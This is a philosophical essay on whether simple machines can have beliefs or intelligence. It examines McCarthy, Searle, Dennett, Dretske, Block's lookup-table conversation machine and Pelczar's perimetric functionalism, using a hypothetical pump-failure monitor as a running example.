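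McCarthy doubted that anyone could write a single formula that picks out the beliefs of every machine, so he proposed criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs to a machine's states. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, include the obvious consequences of some of the others, and change for sensible reasons such as new observations. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also prefer the assignment with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for the behaviour, which is why a stone gets none. The thermostat meets these criteria well enough, although it does no reasoning, because its beliefs come from observation, do not conflict and lead to actions that suit its goal.

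By the same criteria, each build of the pump monitor could have the goal of giving warning and either of two beliefs, that the pump is failing or that it is not. McCarthy would have no reason to treat the builds differently. He thought one advantage of talking about beliefs was that thermostats can share a belief structure even when they measure and represent temperature in different ways.

McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs to a device as simple as a thermostat has only a modest benefit, but he gave an example from his own house. When it became too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, because a stuck valve had kept a controller from turning off the hot water. An engineer investigating a false alarm could similarly ask whether the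 monitor is wrong about the pump or the siren is faulty. For the same reason, McCarthy wanted to say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace.

Ascribing beliefs to the monitor can therefore be useful, but it is less clear that doing so is legitimate by McCarthy's own definition. If we hear that an engineer believes the pump is failing, we expect her to say so when asked, to order parts and to avoid relying on the pump that night. Hearing that the monitor believes it tells us none of this. McCarthy refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", because he wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. McCarthy (1983) added that if we define mind to include most human qualities, we will conclude that present machines have no minds and lose the help that everyday psychology gives us in understanding them. That is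 a good reason to separate belief from humour or love, but a weaker reason to separate it from inference, since drawing conclusions from a belief is much of what we expect a believer to do.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's claim showed what was wrong with "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has cognitive states. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that the study of mind begins from facts such as that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, so a theory that denies these facts is false. He argues that it would also be useless as a science of the mind. If the thermostat has beliefs, he writes, "the mind is everywhere", and the theory cannot explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which is what we wanted to know.

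Searle's objection to attributing beliefs to thermostats is the charge that Block calls liberalism. Searle admits that he asserts the central point without arguing for it, but he gives two considerations in its support. First, real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and he thinks it obvious that nothing in a thermostat could be any of these. Second, he argues that we say a door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our purposes, so it is natural to describe them with metaphors drawn from our own minds.

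The list of qualities is less decisive than it looks. Build C's probability of failure can be 0.82 or 0.98, values that at least resemble a weaker and a stronger belief, and it is not obvious that a belief must be capable of being nervous. The metaphor explanation is plausible for doors, but McCarthy could accept that it explains why we started talking about thermostats this way and still ask whether what we say is true.

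In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery, only to systems for which ascribing beliefs is the best way to express what someone knows about them. If we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will correctly predict that the furnace will turn off. Ascribing beliefs to a light switch gives no similar help. He also compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if every set had at most one member, but leaving out 0 and 1 would make a number system worse.

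The comparison answers part of Searle's objection. A theory of number that includes 0 can still distinguish it from 7, and a theory of belief that includes thermostats can still distinguish them from people, who draw inferences, communicate and have beliefs about their own ignorance. McCarthy's criteria include all of these. But Searle also required the difference between the mental and the non-mental to be intrinsic to the systems, not dependent on the observer. McCarthy's reply refers to what someone knows and how they can best express it. A child may need to think of the thermostat as having beliefs when a heating engineer does not, and it would be strange if the thermostat had beliefs only for one of them.

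### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that belief is objective even though we recognise it by its usefulness in prediction. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its material and surroundings. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set on its dial. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs.

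Dennett claims that being a believer is just being a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity by attributing beliefs and desires to it. One objection is that this strategy works on everything, even a lectern, which stays where it is as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett rules out the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit, so the strategy gave us no new power to predict.

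He then imagines Martians who do not need the strategy even for people, because they could predict every movement on Wall Street from the positions of particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can calculate the motions of his fingers as he dials. But many other finger movements, or another person's voice, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would miss a real pattern, which we describe by saying that the broker wanted the shares and believed the call would get them. So Dennett thinks that we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

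This is a better answer to Searle than McCarthy's, but it supports attributing beliefs to thermostats less strongly than to people. Dennett accepts that engineers can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. He does not think this alone disqualifies it, because the Martians could understand us that way too. However, the Martians would miss a pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour, whereas the pump monitor's table of eight cases already contains any pattern that talk of beliefs would capture. Dennett still counts the thermostat as an intentional system, but calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention.

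### Making the thermostat richer

Dennett's more interesting question is what we would have to add to a thermostat to give its beliefs richer content. He grants it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, but then removes most of their content because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If we connected the same mechanism to other equipment, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it believes that something is too much one way or the other.

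So he imagines giving it more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. The eye must be a general visual system, not just a shivering detector. The device also chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs that the same internal organisation could do. Eventually we cannot imagine another setting in which it would work, and we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

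Dennett finds "no magic moment" in this series when a system begins to represent the world. The systems differ in degree, but so greatly that we can learn very little about how a person works from knowing how a thermostat works.

Dennett's additions to the thermostat do two things, and a system of learned heuristics might manage one without the other. More sensors and actions tie a device to its setting. We could do this for build B by adding hundreds of cues that matter only for pumps, such as the pitch of a squeal or the colour of the oil, and learning a weight for each. The monitor would then be useless on a ventilation fan. But Dennett also wants each belief-like state to follow from others and to serve as a premise for further reasoning, as when the thermostat infers from its location that it is cold outside. A longer list of weights would not supply that, because B's sum would still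 lead only to an alarm.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a "unity condition" for attributing beliefs. He points out that an animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and that no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases. In all of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism explains every occasion on which it closes the switch, and the pump monitor fails for the same reason. The condition does not exclude heuristics as such. Having only one heuristic for finding food would count against an animal, but an animal that relied on twenty unrelated ones could satisfy the condition, provided that they served the same end and it dropped one for another when the first stopped working.

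### Dretske on learned indicators

So far it has not mattered how a system acquired its states. Fred Dretske thought it did matter, and that Dennett's approach could not explain what a belief is. In a passage reproduced in *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske compares a theory of thought to a recipe. Just as a recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient, a recipe for thought cannot list anyone's "interpretive attitudes or explanatory stances". Dennett could reply that a stance's success does not depend on anyone adopting it, but Dretske still wanted to build beliefs from parts that involve no interpreters.

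Dretske set out his account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich 1989) explains it in detail. The account starts from the idea that behaviour is a process in which something inside a system causes a movement. A rat pressing a lever is an example of behaviour, but if I push the rat's paw onto the lever, that is not its behaviour, because the main cause is outside the rat.

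We can ask for two kinds of cause of a movement. Suppose that a friend's garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The *triggering cause* is the rise in temperature, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat and closes a circuit. The *structuring cause* explains why the thermostat is connected to the garage door rather than to the furnace, and so why this internal state produces this movement and not another. In this case, it might be the friend's wish to let the dog out in warm weather.

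Dretske's next notion is *indication*. One condition indicates another if the first reliably depends on the second, as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth. Most indicators represent nothing. An indicator becomes a *representation* when it has the function of indicating something. The metal strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer connected it to the furnace for that purpose. The thermostat therefore contains a representation, but we can't explain it without mentioning the engineer's beliefs and purposes.

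Learning is supposed to supply the same thing without an engineer. For example, a rat might get food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on.

1. At the start, some state in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, but does not make the rat press the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives.
3. After enough repetitions, the brain state comes to cause pressing.
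4. It does so because it indicates the light. If the food had not depended on the light, learning would not have connected that state to the lever.
5. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on, and so represents it.
6. The fact that the state indicates the light now helps to explain why the rat presses the lever when it does.

Dretske regards such a state as a belief, in the sense of an internal map that an animal steers by. On his account, desire also comes from the learning process. As Ludwig (1993) describes it in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, the rat's basic desire for food is its tendency to form these connections when a movement brings food.

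### Build B as a learned indicator

Suppose all the weights in build B were zero before training, so that heat and vibration without recent maintenance produced a sum of 0 and no alarm. Training raised the weights for heat and vibration because, in the plant's records, pumps with those readings were usually failing. Today's readings are the triggering cause of the alarm. The structuring cause, which explains why those readings lead to an alarm at all, is that they usually accompanied failure in the past. Dretske describes the same pattern in the rat, so there is some reason to say that B's warning state (a sum that reaches the threshold) represents a failing pump.

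Suppose an engineer typed B's weights into a twin monitor. The twin's warning state leads to an alarm because she thought it should. Like the strip in the thermostat, the state has only the function she gave it. On Dretske's account, the trained monitor could therefore have a belief while its otherwise identical twin has none.

The account also ranks the three builds in an unexpected order. Build A, the lookup table, qualifies as easily as B, because training put "alarm" in the seventh row for the same reason that it raised B's weights. Build C satisfied more of the common-sense clauses about belief than B, but if anything it has a weaker claim than the other two, because its makers wrote the rule that turns a probability above 0.5 into an alarm. Only the figures that feed into the rule came from the records.

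Most functionalists cannot accept that a state's history matters in this way. Ludwig argues in their favour that if we became convinced that someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain his behaviour by his reasons. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses the best-known case of this kind, a being just like a person who has come about by chance, with no ancestors or history of learning. Defenders of theories like Dretske's have to say that Swampman's states have no content, however well he talks. That is hard to believe about Swampman and much easier to believe about a monitor with three inputs, but the difference may only show that we had no firm opinion about the monitor to begin with.

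Accounts of indication also differ on how reliable an indicator must be. Lockery and Stich describe indication as strong correlation, and by that standard the warning state indicates failure, since about 82 in 100 pumps with those readings are failing. But according to Ludwig, Dretske requires a probability of one under the normal background conditions. By that stricter standard, the warning state indicates only that the pump is hot, shaking and not recently serviced. When a sound pump sets off the alarm, the state represents those readings correctly, and nothing in the monitor is false. A heuristic that works "often enough" will then usually represent its cue and not the condition it was meant to detect.

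### Who chose the training signal?

B's engineers chose the records and decided that alarms should agree with them, which arguably makes them as responsible for the trained monitor as for its twin. But those choices alone cannot disqualify B, because an experimenter also decided that the rat would get food for pressing the lever when the light was on. If the rat has a belief anyway, it is because the rat was already disposed to repeat whatever brought food, so the experimenter did not have to decide that food would be a reward.

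B has nothing like that disposition. The engineers' training program compared the alarms with the records and changed the weights, but the engineers disconnected that program when the monitor went into service. If each past pump was marked "failing" on a mechanic's judgement, his beliefs are also among the ingredients, which Dretske's rule about recipes forbids.

The engineers could repair both faults by giving the monitor a flow meter that detects when a pump stops working, and by letting it keep adjusting its own weights so that the alarm comes before such stoppages. They would still have built the mechanism that adjusts the weights, but evolution built the rat's learning mechanism too, and the alarm would depend on what the monitor's readings had indicated about that pump rather than on what anyone thought about it. For Dretske, then, it matters a great deal whether the monitor does its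 own learning or is only trained by its engineers.

Ludwig has a deeper objection, which applies to the rat as much as to B. A state acquires the function of indicating something only after learning has connected it to a movement, so the function cannot explain that connection. The correlation in the plant's records explains why B's warning state causes an alarm, and that correlation held before the state had any content. One could reply that mentioning the content is a way of pointing to the earlier correlation. Ludwig asks why we should not simply mention the correlation, as an engineer would in B's case. The objection leaves open whether learning gives a state its content, but it undermines Dretske's claim that the content then explains the behaviour.

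### What the alarm is about

Even if B's warning state represents something, it is hard to say what. *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) raises this problem for the rat. The state that indicates the light also indicates that a switch is closed, that pressing the bar will produce a piece of Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Dretske says that the state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but he relies on an intuitive idea of function, and Stich's intuitions do not tell him which of these the state has the function of indicating. B's warning state could likewise represent that the pump is hot and shaking, that a bearing is failing, that the pump will soon stop, or that a mechanic would write "failing" in the records.

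The problem is worse because what an internal state indicates also depends on the surroundings. Stich imagines birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. At one end of the region where the birds live, there are also many viceroys, which look the same but are harmless to eat, so the birds' internal state indicates only "monarch or viceroy". At the other end there are no viceroys, and the state indicates monarchs. Viceroys gradually become rarer in between, with no principled point at which the content changes. When a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, we cannot say whether it has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the general difficulty the disjunction problem. The pump monitor might face it with misaligned shafts, which also make a pump run hot and shake. If they are common at a plant, an alarm for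 one may be a correct report of "bad bearing or bad shaft".

Dennett's richer thermostat suggests a partial remedy. Suppose a monitor learned to respond to heat and vibration, then to a squeal, and then to metal in the oil, because each accompanied failing bearings. These cues have little in common except what they are signs of, so it becomes more reasonable to say that the alarm is about bearings. The cues still would not show whether the alarm means "a bearing is failing" or "the pump will soon stop", since both would accompany every cue. But people's beliefs are also sometimes vague, and uncertain content is a weaker objection to B than the absence of anything that functions as a belief.

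### One indicator on its own

Ludwig's objection is harder to answer. It builds on the familiar point that a belief affects behaviour only together with other beliefs and desires. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may strike you or do nothing. The learning process Dretske describes connects one state to one kind of movement. It can explain that movement, but not the many others that the same belief might cause in different circumstances.

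Dretske could say that learning gives a state a flexible role, so that it leads to different movements depending on which other states accompany it. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could produce such a role, because it strengthens only the connections that led to a reward. Whether or not he is right about animals, the changed-cost test showed that B lacks this flexibility.

The rat is a slightly better candidate for belief. Stich describes a *hungry* rat that presses the bar when the light comes on, so the state that indicates the light acts together with another state, hunger, that varies separately. Lockery and Stich nevertheless conclude that Dretske's account leaves out necessary features of human mental representation, although they think it identifies a kind of representation that is useful in animal psychology. Stich calls the rat's state a belief "or at least a proto-belief".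 If "proto-belief" fits the rat, B would need at least something like hunger before the term fitted the monitor too.

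## The thought experiment of a machine that looks up its answers

The pump monitor does so little that it is hard to feel sure it has beliefs. In contrast, the machine that Block described in 1981 can converse as sensibly as a person for an hour, but only by looking up answers that its programmers stored beforehand. Philosophers call it Blockhead. It works like build A, which stores a response for every input, and it has a mind according to one kind of functionalism but not the other.

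### The definition that Block attacks

Block argues against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing Test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms for a fixed period, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which answers come from the machine. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

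A crude behaviourist could define intelligence as passing the test. Block repairs this definition before attacking it, so that his example does not depend on careless wording. A machine might pass by accident or fail for an irrelevant reason, so the definition should require a disposition to pass. Judges may also be easy to fool, or may reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style, so Block removes the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say which replies are "sensible" without relying on the notion of intelligence.

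Finally, Block replaces "disposition" with "capacity". Someone who is paralysed, or who thinks it wiser to seem stupid, has no disposition to reply sensibly but still has the capacity. Roughly, a disposition consists of facts of the form "given input *i*, the system emits output *o*". A capacity adds a condition about the system's internal state, as in "given state *s* and input *i*, the system emits *o*". Block calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception. On this view, intelligence (or at least conversational intelligence) is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

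Psychologism contradicts even this generous version of behaviourism. It implies that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, while one was fully intelligent and the other had no intelligence because of how it processed information. Block needs only one convincing example of the unintelligent system.

### How the machine works

English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed exchanges is finite. Block imagines a large and clever team that lists every exchange in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. What counts as sensible depends on the context, so nonsense is a sensible reply to "Let's see you talk nonsense". To make the replies convincing, the team might answer as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

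The team records the list on tape, and the machine uses it as follows.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.
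5. The machine and the judge carry on in this way until the hour is over.

In another version, the programmers store a tree. They choose one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on. The machine follows the branch that matches the conversation so far. This avoids much duplication, but Block considers the machine no more intelligent.

The monitor that sounds the alarm only after two warning readings in a row can serve as a small example. Its machine table needed two states. Suppose engineers instead build it as a tree for a shift with three readings, each either a warning (W) or normal (N). The tree stores two responses for the first reading, four for the second and eight for the third, fourteen in all. Three of them are alarms, for the histories WW, NWW and WWW. During the shift, the tree behaves exactly as the two-state machine does.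 But the two-state machine is in the same state, S2, whenever the last reading was a warning, whereas the tree has a separate entry for each of the seven histories that end in W. If someone made a mistake in the entry for NWW, the entry for WW could still be right.

If the programmers do their job, Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything that anyone types in the hour, so it meets the definition. Block nevertheless thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If so, the capacity for sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence, and psychologism is true. (Nobody could actually store so many conversations, but Block replies that a definition of intelligence must hold in merely possible cases too.)

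The argument also applies beyond typed conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. That is no reason to call the Martians unintelligent. But there are only finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a response to each sequence, and so build a robot that acted as intelligently as a person in every situation but only looked up what to do.

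### Echoes and richness

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers. When the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation, so the credit belongs to her. Block doesn't think the same is true of every machine that people design. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it.

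A two-way radio also gives sensible replies without being intelligent, but a person at the other end has to hear each question. The table machine's programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything. The machine therefore has a capacity that the radio lacks, so only the machine satisfies the definition.

Another objection is that Block has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning, because we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do. Block answers with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster to move, makes the same move against the second, copies the second's reply in his game with the first, and so on. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Once we find this out, we stop treating the games as evidence that Jones is a genius, without changing what we mean by intelligence.

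Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". The chess story suggests a different reason, that the machine echoes its programmers, but Block denies this in a footnote. He thinks the programmers only explain why the machine seems cleverer than it is. An identical machine could come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo, and he thinks it would be just as unintelligent.

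The argument then depends on how simple a machine can be and still be intelligent. Block says that the table machine lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, and that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he cannot say much more, but he thinks he does not have to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one. The comparison is fair as long as everyone agrees that the table machine is mindless, but Pelczar does not, and Block would need an account of richness to persuade him.

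An appeal to richness might also seem chauvinist. Creatures whose processing was unlike ours could have their own concept of "shmintelligence", which would exclude us, and it is not obvious why our concept should be better than theirs. But Block objects only that the machine's way of producing sensible behaviour is too simple. He does not object to it for differing from people, since his Martians differ from people too.

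Block also considers what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He compares this to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist must admit that if he were God, God would exist, but he can remain an atheist. Similarly, if "intelligence" refers to whatever human brains do, Block would have to call his machine intelligent if human brains did the same thing, but he can still deny that they do. The evidence supports him, since you can reply to an argument you have never heard before, and it would be absurd to suppose that someone had recorded the argument and your reply and put them both in your brain. But in his footnotes he says that even a word tied to human processing would carry some minimal requirement, which a machine that only searches a list would fail.

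### What the case does to functionalism

Block says that psychologism helps people who doubt functionalism. If your best friend turned out to have a head full of little men, like the body in Block's earlier example, some functionalists would say that you should still think him intelligent, because internal differences matter only if they affect actual or potential behaviour. This defence fails if the table machine has no mind.

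But only an input-output functionalist needs this defence. A mainstream functionalist can say that your friend is intelligent because the little men reproduce the right internal organisation, and that the table machine is unintelligent because it has nothing like that organisation. If Block's verdict on the thought experiment is correct, it refutes input-output criteria for having a mind, but not mainstream functionalism.

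Block comes close to saying this himself. He considers a robot whose computer contains a description of your psychological mechanisms and uses it to work out what you would do. To make the robot's lack of thought more vivid, he replaces the computer with a little man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual about you. When someone asks the robot for its favourite philosopher, the little man deduces that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and causes the robot to make it. Block doubts that the robot thinks, but he believes that some systems run by little men would be intelligent. He says that denying intelligence to this one is justified because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among our mental states, which is the sort of reason a mainstream functionalist would give.

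The case causes more trouble for the simplest machine-table version. Pelczar describes a table machine in which a computer running an enormous Excel workbook controls a human body. Each row of a sheet lists a possible pattern of sensory signals, the muscle signals to send in response, and the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, the same input would always produce the same output, as in build A, and the system could not learn. The monitor that waits for two warning readings fits on two sheets, one for S1 and one for S2.

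A workbook of this kind is a machine table in another format. If psychologists found the table that describes you, someone could type it into a workbook, and a functionalist who identified your mental states with states of the table would have to say that the computer running it had them too. To deny this, a mainstream functionalist has to require something more detailed, such as several states that exist at the same time and affect one another. Pelczar describes mainstream functionalists as looking at detailed processing throughout the brain, which would exclude the workbook.

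Block's judgment about his machine is still an intuition, and he accepts that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan pointed out that if you were the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that they amounted to experience. Block therefore asks where an intuition comes from, and he traces this one to the machine's extremely simple processing. That is a better basis than surprise alone, but it assumes that simplicity matters, which Pelczar denies.

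### Is the fault in what the machine says?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine has no intelligence but thinks Block is wrong about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, and that the example actually supports a version of behaviourism. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, he says we know the machine is unintelligent because it can reproduce only the answers people gave it. If they had given it unintelligent answers, it would answer unintelligently. He argues that we can know the machine only reproduces people's answers without knowing anything about its mechanism, and that it fools the judge only because the judge does not know this.

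Ben-Yami holds that the criteria for what someone thinks or wants must concern things that are public or could become public. He does not want to return to the older behaviourism, and his criteria are not limited to behaviour, but they exclude unknown processes in the brain.

Ben-Yami's objection is right about how we reach our verdict. Block tells us that the programmers wrote every answer, and most readers probably decide at that point, before they think about how the machine searches the tape. But the origin of the answers is probably not a fact about linguistic behaviour. Whatever the judge had typed during the hour, the machine would have replied as sensibly as Aunt Bertha. If she would have learned a new word from the judge and used it correctly ten minutes later, so would the machine. People would also answer differently if others had taught them differently, so Ben-Yami has to rely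 on the fact that the programmers supplied the machine's answers one by one.

The accidental machine is a harder case for him because nobody gave it any answers. He could say that it still only reproduces what is on its tape, but that is a claim about its mechanism. He could add that anyone can open the machine and read the tape, which makes the mechanism public. His view would then allow internal processing to matter if we can discover it, and Block could accept that.

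### Dependence on earlier states

In a 2007 passage that Pelczar quotes, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object to how the machine's states are causally related over time. In a simple device such as a sundial or carburettor, the state that makes it work on Monday is a major cause of the state that makes it work on Tuesday. A person's responses on Tuesday also depend on what has happened to her and what she has thought since Monday, but her earlier thoughts still help produce her later ones. A machine that works through a tree lacks these dependences, they argue, because its makers wrote down nearly all of it in advance and "the only thing that varies is which node is active."

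In the two-state monitor, a warning reading puts the machine into S2, and S2 then helps cause the alarm if another warning arrives. In the miniature tree, a first warning only determines which branch the machine takes. The alarm at the end of that branch was stored before the shift began, and the first warning did nothing to produce it.

Pelczar replies that the later states of a table machine do depend on the earlier ones. The sheet open now depends on which sheets were open before and what signals arrived, and it determines how the machine will respond. The machine therefore adapts, although by a different method from ours. He thinks the only remaining difference is that someone wrote down all its possible responses beforehand.

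To show that this does not matter, Pelczar imagines a demon with perfect knowledge who wrote down every possible input-output state of his brain before he was born. If the notebook just sat on a shelf, it would not stop him from thinking. He then supposes that his brain states have no power to produce the next ones. Instead, at each moment the demon uses the previous states and the new input to look up the next state in the notebook, and puts the brain into that state. Many early modern philosophers believed that God caused all change in roughly this way. They may have been wrong, but their theory did not imply that nobody had beliefs.

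This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a system can't have a mind if its states were written down in advance, or that thoughts must cause later thoughts without help. It is less convincing as a defence of the table machine. The demon puts Pelczar's brain into a complete human brain state each time, with all its internal organisation, so his belief about the weather and his desire to stay dry could still be separate states of it. The workbook's open sheet may contain nothing we could identify as either. A mainstream functionalist could accept that Pelczar keeps his mind in the demon's world and still deny that the workbook has one.

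A similar problem affects inference. If you infer that the sun is about to rise because the rooster is crowing and crows only at sunrise, your conclusion has to depend on the other two beliefs. Unconnected thoughts with the same contents would not be an inference. Pelczar claims that the table machine meets this condition if beliefs are input-output states, because its input-output states depend on one another in the same way as yours. His claim is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that beliefs are input-output states. He adds that an input-output functionalist could identify each belief with a state of the whole brain and say that the state's input-output properties make it a belief. She could then give the same account of inference as a mainstream functionalist.

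### Two arguments for the opposite verdict

Pelczar thinks the table machine would have a mind like yours. The first premise of his causal argument is that our cognitive features are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour and dispositions that we take as evidence of a mind. The second is that input-output features of our brains are primarily responsible for that behaviour and those dispositions. Dispositions are better evidence than behaviour. For example, an atheist actor may behave like a believer on stage, but he is still disposed to deny offstage that God exists.

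A feature is "primarily responsible" if it is usually the immediate cause of the behaviour and directly sustains the dispositions. Pelczar regards the first premise as a platitude. We ordinarily suppose that a belief directly causes the behaviour that reveals it. A mainstream functionalist would deny this premise, because she thinks that beliefs lie deeper in the brain.

He calls the second premise uncontroversial, but one could question it too. Builds A and B have the same input-output features when heat and vibration set off the alarm, yet a stored entry causes the alarm in A, while a sum that reaches the threshold causes it in B. Saying that the alarm sounded because the monitor is disposed to sound it in response to those readings seems like saying that a glass broke because it was brittle. Block reports that Gilbert Ryle thought brittleness was just the fact of breaking easily and caused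 nothing. Pelczar's input-output features also include the activity of the neurons that send signals to the body. That activity does cause movement, but it seems to come too late in the process to be a belief.

Pelczar's other argument is evolutionary:

1. The main properties that evolution gave our brains are cognitive.
2. The main properties that evolution gave our brains are those that dispose our bodies to behave in advantageous ways.
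3. Our cognitive properties are therefore those that dispose our bodies to behave in these ways.
4. The properties that do this are input-output properties.
5. Our cognitive properties are therefore input-output properties.

He excludes the control of breathing, heartbeat and other automatic functions. Natural selection also shaped the brain's internal wiring, but he argues that it did so mainly because of the behaviour the wiring made possible.

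Here too, a mainstream functionalist would deny the first premise. She could say that the brain's main function is to produce advantageous behaviour, and that it does this by thinking. The dispute would then be whether thinking is like flying, which birds and aeroplanes both do, or like flapping, which only birds do. Pelczar admits that the argument leaves room for this reply. The training of the pump monitor is ambiguous in the same way. Engineers kept B's weights because they produced the right alarms, and other weights that produced the same alarms would have served equally well. So we know what training favoured, but if B had a belief, we could not tell from this whether the belief was the pattern of alarms or the calculation that produced it.

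Pelczar's argument therefore rests mostly on his claim that nobody has given a good reason to require particular inner features. Besides adaptiveness and inference, he considers whether intelligence requires efficient search or data compression, and answers that these save resources but do not determine whether a system thinks. His case against such requirements is stronger than his positive arguments, but it also depends on how he describes the requirements, and he does not list the requirement that beliefs and desires be separate states.

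### Perimetric functionalism

Pelczar calls his theory *perimetric functionalism* because it identifies cognitive properties with properties of the brain's perimeter. These properties are the activity of the brain's input and output elements at various times and how its outputs are disposed to depend on earlier inputs. They are intrinsic, meaning a brain could have them even if nothing else existed.

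Pelczar's theory makes mental states depend only on the brain's intrinsic input-output profile, to avoid problems with earlier theories. If a belief had to produce behavioural dispositions, a completely paralysed person would have no beliefs. D. M. Armstrong required only the power to produce suitable behaviour, but this gives a brain too many mental states. Suppose surgeons reconnected a sane man's nerves so that the same brain activity made him act insanely. His brain would have had the power to produce insane behaviour all along, though he was never insane. David Lewis avoided this result by considering what a state normally does in the person's population. But a paralysed person who came into existence by chance would be the only member of his population, and would therefore have no beliefs even if his brain were exactly like yours.

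Suppose a region deep inside the brain is in one state when you believe a claim and in another when you disbelieve it. A surgeon switches it from disbelief to belief and rewires its connections so that nothing at the perimeter changes. Perimetric functionalism implies that you still disbelieve the claim. One objection is that you could tell otherwise by introspection. Pelczar replies that people are often wrong about their own beliefs. He suggests that introspection may itself be a monitor that relies on a cue, checking a convenient part of the brain that usually varies with the belief. Similarly, a dashboard gauge reports the temperature of a thermometer attached to the engine, and is wrong about the engine if the thermometer comes loose.

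In another objection, extra equipment surrounds your brain and gives the whole system the input-output profile of Jackie Chan's brain, so that it controls a body like his and speaks Chinese. It would be odd if this gave you knowledge of Chinese. Pelczar replies that there would be two thinkers, one with your beliefs and one with Chan's, and that your brain would serve as the second thinker's internal wiring.

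On Pelczar's theory, a system perimetrically similar to a thinking being has a similar mind, but the theory does not specify which systems think in the first place. Pelczar accepts that if we found living alien brains in vats, with inputs and outputs unlike any we knew, we could not use his theory to work out what they believed. We have to start with ourselves and attribute minds to other systems based on their similarity to us. A monitor with three inputs and one output has almost no perimetric similarity to a human brain, so the theory offers little reason to attribute beliefs to any of the three builds.

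### From stored answers to learned heuristics

Block's complaint about echoes has much less force against build B than against the table machine. No programmer decided that heat and vibration together should produce an alarm; B learned this from records of past pumps. The records may include mechanics' judgements, but B combines many of them into a rule that none of the mechanics needed to know. Build A came from the same records, however, and is still a lookup table. A learned system can therefore escape the complaint about echoes while working in exactly the way that Block considers unintelligent.

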